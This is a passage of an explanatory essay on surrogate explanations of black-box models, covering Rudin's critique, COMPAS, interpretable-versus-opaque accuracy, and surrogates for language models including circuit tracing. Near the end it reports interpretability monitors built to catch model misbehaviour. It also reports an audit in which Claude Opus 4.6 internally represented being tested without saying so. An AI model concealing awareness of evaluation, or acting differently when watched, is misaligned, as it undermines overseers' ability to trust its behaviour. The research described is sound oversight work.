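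The most serious of Rudin's objections to surrogates is therefore that they may use different features from the model, and Rudin also considers this more important than imperfect agreement. Rudin proposes calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". The bank's surrogate would then be acceptable, since the model does reject 95% of overdrawn applicants.

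### What an approximation of COMPAS can show

Rudin's main example of this confusion is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Its formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of racial bias. As Rudin describes it, ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too.

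Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. She thinks this may also be the main flaw that a group of criminologists found in the analysis.

An invented score shows how this could happen. Suppose the score depends only on age: people aged 20 get 8 points, and people aged 40 or 60 get 2. There are two groups with different mixes of ages:

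| | Aged 20 | Aged 40 | Aged 60 | Average age | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 40 | 4.4 |
| Group 2 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40 | 3.2 |

A linear model with age and group as its inputs can't reproduce the sharp drop after 20. Because both groups have the same average age, it gives group membership a coefficient of 1.2 points, the whole difference in average score. Yet two people of the same age always get the same score from the original model, whatever their group.

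The example shows that a coefficient for race doesn't prove that a formula uses race, but it leaves open whether COMPAS does. Comparing people of exactly the same age and with the same record would avoid the problem with straight lines. However, COMPAS draws on more than 130 factors, and some may be socio-economic and therefore correlated with race, so any remaining difference could come from those. The groups' average scores differ either way, and whether that difference is unfair is a separate question from whether race appears in the formula.

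Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that their owners keep secret. According to its documentation, COMPAS is the second type and would be readable if the company published it. Publishing it would be more informative than any improvement in surrogates.

### When a partly wrong explanation is still useful

People who need an explanation often can't replace the model, because it belongs to someone else. A defendant can't make a court switch from COMPAS to a readable score. Rudin suggests changing the law to ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Until such a law takes effect, anyone who wants to challenge a decision has to study the model that made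 it.

An audit can also succeed with a surrogate that is wrong in many places, as long as the auditor checks what it shows against the original model. Bastani and colleagues found the fault in their diabetes model this way. Rudin accepts that explanations can help in such cases. A network for detecting pneumonia had learned to use the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that even an explanation of a black box would have revealed this.

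Such an audit can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. An auditor who relied on the bank's surrogate would test overdrafts and find that they make no difference, but might never think to test missed payments.

Several philosophers deny that an explanation must follow the model's own reasoning. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli argues that people can often judge whether a decision is justified from an explanation that resembles the reasons people give for their actions and lets them track the system's behaviour. This standard is lower than Rudin's, but the bank's surrogate still fails it, because it stops tracking the model's behaviour when an applicant pays off an overdraft.

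Approximation is also normal in science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that scientists have not usually required their theories to be strictly true, and that they deliberately include distortions, called idealisations. Physicists, for example, treat gas molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false but explains a great deal about pressure and temperature. Fleisher (2022) argues in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* that surrogates can provide genuine understanding in the same way, even though they work quite differently from their targets.

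The comparison with the ideal gas law works best for a surrogate that leaves out minor influences. The bank's surrogate instead replaces the only feature that matters with one that has no effect. Physicists also know roughly when the law fails, such as at high pressure, whereas a surrogate usually comes without this information. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says researchers should present such explanations as approximations and test them rigorously, which would help to distinguish the two kinds of surrogate. Testing is especially necessary because researchers have shown that people can deliberately construct misleading explanations.

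### Are readable models as accurate?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a "myth", mainly for structured data (tables whose columns are meaningful features). In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed data set. It made a bigger difference when the team read the models, because this led them to errors in the data. A 2018 credit-scoring competition required entrants to build a black box and then explain it, but interpretable models performed equally well.

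For predicting arrests, Rudin gives a model that consists of three rules. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences
- the person has more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list has error rates similar to those of COMPAS. It is also easier to apply correctly. If each of the 130 entries that COMPAS needs had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

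CORELS, the program that found the list, minimises the share of training cases that a list gets wrong plus a penalty λ for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be worth including. CORELS found the best possible list for this data, by this measure, in under a minute. The list could replace COMPAS, but it doesn't explain how COMPAS works because it was fitted to predict arrests and not COMPAS's scores.

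Craven started instead from the claim that neural networks have a more suitable inductive bias for some problems. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to prefer some models over others that fit the data equally well. Neural networks predict better on some tasks, and there are others that few methods that produce readable models could do at all. For instance, the method used to train the elevator network needs a model that outputs continuous values and can be updated after every example.

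Craven and Rudin both begin with the fact that many different models fit the same data. For Craven, this makes the choice of learning method important. Rudin concludes that if many models are nearly equally accurate, at least one of them is probably readable. Her argument is not a proof, and such a model may be hard to find. Surrogates can mislead for the same reason, since a surrogate may give nearly the same answers as the original model but use different features.

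Craven's results are compatible with Rudin's view. He compared networks with trees grown one test at a time, and Rudin considers such trees a weak example of what readable models can do. TREPAN's trees were readable and more accurate than C4.5's on every classification task Craven tried, so better readable models existed, though he needed a network to find them.

Recent comparisons give Rudin considerable support. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) found no strict trade-off for data in tables. In the heart-attack study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured accuracy by the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above one who has not. After they removed two features that could reveal an earlier diagnosis, all ten models scored between 0.8395 and 0.8440, with the EBM at 0.8430. Removing the two features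 had lowered every score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the remaining gap between the best and worst models.

Results are less even across many data sets. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, compared models on four collections with 386 data sets in total, using at most 1,600 training examples for each. The strongest model was TabICLv2, a tabular foundation model. Such a model learns from many tables in advance and can then make predictions for a new table without further training. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

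| Model | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (opaque) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |
| CatBoost, boosted trees (opaque) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| EBM (readable) | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression (readable) | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |

The EBM nearly matched CatBoost on two of the collections and trailed it by one or two points on the others. It trailed TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, about 3.5 on average. Rudin's premise was therefore close to true for the best opaque models of 2018, but foundation models have since widened the gap on small data sets. The heart-attack study, which had about 265,000 training examples, found no such gap, so the gap may shrink as data sets grow.

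Average results don't show whether a particular hospital or bank needs a black box. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking of the methods for classification. An organisation would therefore have to try several readable methods before concluding that it does.

Eisenberg and colleagues also tried to combine the two approaches. For each new case, their method fits a linear rule to TabICLv2's outputs and predicts with that rule, so the surrogate becomes the model. Its accuracy is only 1.1 points below TabICLv2's on average. The coefficients show exactly how the rule calculates its score. But TabICLv2 still supplies the outputs for fitting the rule and determines which past cases count as similar, so a feature with a coefficient of zero can still affect the prediction, as Eisenberg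 and colleagues point out.

All these comparisons use tabular data, for which readable alternatives are easiest to build. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen ask what people should do if explanations of black boxes don't work and interpretable models can't be scaled up enough to replace black boxes. They think this question is becoming more important as large general-purpose models spread.

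## Can surrogates explain large language models?

Surrogates can explain parts of what a large language model does, such as its decisions on a narrow task or its answer to one prompt. Nobody has yet built a readable surrogate for everything such a model does. TREPAN was designed for networks that take a fixed list of features and answer with one of a few classes, whereas a language model takes in almost any text and produces more text.

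### What changes when the answer is text

Craven's promoter task also used strings of letters as inputs, but each string had exactly 57 positions, each at a fixed distance from the point where a gene might begin. The twelfth word of a prompt has no such fixed meaning, so a test on word 12 of one prompt is useless for the next. Language models also have far more possible inputs. The promoter task allows about 2 × 10^34, while a prompt of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10^470.

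Researchers therefore have to choose the features. They can explain one answer using the parts of its prompt, as LIME does. To explain a whole task, they need features that any prompt might have, such as "asks about weapons", and someone or something has to decide whether each prompt has them.

Queries also cost money. If a provider charges $2 per million tokens and each query uses 1,000 tokens, TREPAN's largest tree, with up to 630,000 queries, would cost up to $1,260. A LIME explanation with 5,000 altered copies would cost $10, or 5,000 times as much as the answer it explains.

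It is also unclear what counts as the same answer. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" differ as text but not in meaning, and a model that picks its words partly at random may give both to the same prompt. One solution is to study only tasks with a few possible answers. Another is to keep the original answer and measure how likely the model would be to write it after a change to the prompt. The usual measure is perplexity,

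exp(−(1/T) · Σ_t log p_t),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_t is the probability that the model gives to token t after the prompt and the earlier tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the probabilities to 0.1, it rises to 10, which suggests that the sentence mattered. But perplexity also rises if the model would now express the same fact in different words.

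### Altering the prompt

Deleting single words often leaves broken text, much as TREPAN could generate impossible patients. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) therefore adapts LIME to remove whole sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) keeps words as the features but uses a second language model to fill each gap with fluent text, and reports more stable and plausible explanations than with random deletions. The explanation depends partly on what the second model writes.

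*Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) fits a weighted linear model to changes in generated text. For an OpenAI model, the surrogate had an R² of 0.71 with 32 altered prompts. R² was highest with 32 prompts for all three models tested, although more prompts generally reduced the error for two of them. Overfitting is a possible reason if R² was calculated on the same prompts used to fit the surrogate. A linear model with six features fitted to 32 cases of pure noise has an average R² of 0.19 on those cases, compared with 0.02 when fitted to 256.

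A linear surrogate also can't represent combinations of words, like "not bad" in the earlier example. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, fit a more flexible surrogate and then simplify it:

1. Mask random subsets of the prompt's words or sentences.
2. Run the language model on each masked prompt and record a number, such as the perplexity of the original answer.
3. Fit gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, to predict that number from the masks.
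4. Rewrite the boosted trees as a sum of terms, each for one feature or one combination of features, and keep the largest.

The terms come from a Fourier transform. Each term corresponds to one combination of features and has a coefficient, which is multiplied by +1 if the prompt keeps an even number of those features and by −1 if it keeps an odd number. With n features there are 2^n possible terms, but a few usually account for most of the output.

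In the five-input network from the first section, 10 of the 32 coefficients are nonzero. A surrogate with only the single-feature terms has an R² of 0.58 over all 32 inputs. Adding the three pairs that combine x1 with x2, x3 or x5 raises it to 0.83. One combination of three features and one of four account for the remaining 0.17.

Searching all combinations would take too many queries, so ProxySPEX relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues call hierarchy, in which the smaller combinations inside an important combination usually matter too. For each of the largest terms, they calculated the share of its combinations with one feature fewer that were also among the largest. The average was above 80% on film reviews and image captions. For the ten terms of the five-input network, it is 82.5%. Boosted trees suit this pattern because they add one test at a time. However, Butler and colleagues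 measured it in a small text classifier and a model that matches images with captions, not in models that write text.

The main experiments included two question-answering tasks with Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Butler and colleagues measured fidelity by R² on 1,000 new masks per prompt. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear surrogate, depending on the number of queries. It matched an earlier method, SPEX, with about a tenth as many queries. For 100 features, they used about 1,300 to 5,300 queries, while SPEX needs about 20,000.

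Another test measured how much the original model's output changed when the features each surrogate ranked as most influential were removed. Removing ProxySPEX's choices changed the output over 20% more than removing the linear surrogate's. This is better evidence than R² alone because it tests the explanation on the model itself.

However, the fidelity figures come from prompts with about half their words removed. A random subset of a 400-word text nearly always keeps between 170 and 230 words, so the surrogate is trained on almost no texts close to the original. LIME, by contrast, varies how much it removes and gives more weight to copies closer to the original. ProxySPEX also needs about 200 terms to keep the boosted trees' fidelity, which is a lot to read for an explanation of one answer.

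### Turning a model's decisions into rules

When a language model has only a few possible answers, researchers can extract rules for the whole task. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) does this for Granite Guardian and Llama Guard, which label prompts as harmful or harmless.

The method first explains single decisions. In one example, the judge wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. A separate language model suggests concepts in favour of each label. LIME then finds the words that influenced the judge, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless, and another model call discards any concept that these words don't support. This produces a rule of the form "harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context",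 which a developer could use to add an exception for cooking.

Their method, GloVE, describes the judge's decisions in general. It groups similar concepts and has a language model propose a common label for each group. It then keeps the label that follows from the most concepts, merges those concepts, and repeats. Merging preserves the links between reasons for and against a decision, so the final rules still have a "despite" part.

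The table gives fidelity in per cent on six of the seven data sets. GELPE is an earlier method that fits a list of rules to the words in the prompts.

| Data set | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | Llama Guard, GloVE | Llama Guard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
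| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SST | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |

Gajcin and colleagues conclude that GloVE outperforms the baseline, GELPE. That is true for Granite Guardian, although GELPE's fidelity on SST was only 22%, and reversing all its answers would have given 78%. For Llama Guard, GloVE had higher fidelity on only one of these six data sets.

The highest agreement figures, on HarmBench and SST, are the least informative. Both datasets consist of harmful requests, so a rule that labels everything harmful would closely match any judge that rarely misses one. On BeaverTails, which is more mixed, both methods matched Llama Guard in 73% of cases, but GloVE's F1 score was 0.70 and GELPE's was 0.16, probably because GELPE's rules labeled almost everything harmless.

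GloVE's rules are easy to read but harder to apply than TREPAN's. Anyone can check whether cholesterol exceeds 200, but deciding whether a prompt contains "distressing imagery" takes judgement, and GloVE leaves that to a language model. The surrogate is therefore partly opaque itself. In a user study, the rules improved people's understanding of the judge only marginally.

### Building a replacement for part of the network

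Researchers with access to a model's internals can fit surrogates to its parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) with an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

In each layer of a transformer, attention is typically followed by a block of ordinary units, the MLP, which processes each position in the text separately. Both add their results to a list of numbers for that position, called the residual stream. Single MLP units often respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes them hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the MLPs using a much larger set of units, which they call features, with only a few active at a time.

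The features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x_ℓ and take the values

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ),

where E_ℓ is a table of learned weights and JumpReLU sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. A feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. The imitation of layer ℓ's output is therefore a sum over all layers k up to ℓ, with a second set of learned weights, D:

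ŷ_ℓ = Σ_k D_(k→ℓ) · a_k.

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the real output y_ℓ, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might make the model more likely to output "basketball".

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Training a transcoder takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 graphics processor.

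Replacing all the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Like TREPAN's tree, the transcoder learns from recorded inputs and outputs of the original model. But TREPAN fits one small model to the network's final answers, while circuit tracing fits a very large one to the output of every MLP and leaves attention unchanged. Circuit tracing is therefore closer to decompositional extraction, except that it trains new units and describes those instead of the existing ones.

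### How often the replacement gives the same output

The best replacement for the research model agreed with it on the most likely next token for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts where the original model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. If the 50% rate applied to every token independently, the two models would agree on a whole ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts.

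Small errors accumulate from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activity, but in the replacement model it receives inputs already distorted by the imitations of earlier layers. A decision tree that replaces a network in driving a car has the same problem, because its earlier errors affect the inputs it receives later.

How often a replacement matches the original also depends on the model and the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched it on 98.7% of tokens, but the prompts came from a study of how AI agents handle memory. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, still reports a match rate of about 50% for a full replacement on more varied text.

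### What the error terms do

Because a full replacement is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues explain single prompts with a local replacement model. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes the difference: a full replacement uses only the transcoder's reconstructions, while a local one corrects them with the reconstruction error. For a given prompt, the correction at each layer is

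e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ.

The local model adds e_ℓ back as a constant and freezes the attention patterns and scaling factors that the original model used on that prompt. Its output then matches the original model's exactly.

Adding an error term makes the transcoder's output match the MLP's however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is good. If the MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder 7, the error term is 3 and the total is 10. If a changed prompt makes the MLP output 4 and the transcoder 5, keeping the old error term gives 8 instead of 4. Each new prompt therefore requires running the original model again to compute the error term, whereas TREPAN's tree can classify new cases without the network.

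The local model gives an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the tokens, features and error terms affect one another and the output. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. In a test of this account, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91.

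The graph's error terms have no explanation. The replacement score measures the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens rather than from error terms. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a score of 0.617 for its new transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model, so about 38% of the influence still started from error terms. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), removing such terms severely disrupts the model.

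Error terms sometimes hide what a researcher wants to know. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from, because nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. Frozen attention leaves a different gap. When asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Haiku answered B. The graph linked this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked out 1945, because that happened through attention.

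### Matching outputs with different steps

Even an accurate transcoder may compute its outputs differently from the original model. Suppose the original computes B from A in one layer and C from B in a later one. A cross-layer feature for A can write both B and C directly, which lowers the sparsity penalty because only one feature is active instead of two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose true steps are known. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single-step computations. The bank's surrogate had the same problem, but here the training objective itself can favour the wrong explanation.

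Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and check it by changing features in the original model. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. When they disturbed both the local replacement and the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but grew less similar in later layers. The graphs are therefore useful for suggesting mechanisms to test, and short chains in them are more trustworthy than long ones.

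### The state of the research in late 2026

Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have jointly replicated and extended circuit tracing. But two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was shifting from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems.

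Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into readable components, but that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now focuses more on work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may no longer be enough to catch misbehaviour. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity.

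One way to inspect a language model's internal activity is to translate it into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of internal values in words and another to recover the values from the description. The better the recovery, the more information the description must contain. Accurate recovery is a kind of fidelity, but it doesn't guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal values represented that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these cases with other methods.

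Others doubt that a second model is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that a network's own units are mostly readable, so researchers can study them directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) offers some support, finding that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, cites Goodfire's result that removing the weakest 92% of unit activations in one type of model raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

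The claim is disputed. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Readable units would remove the need to train a transcoder and so avoid its reconstruction errors, but they would not answer Craven's objection that unit-by-unit descriptions get longer as the network grows.
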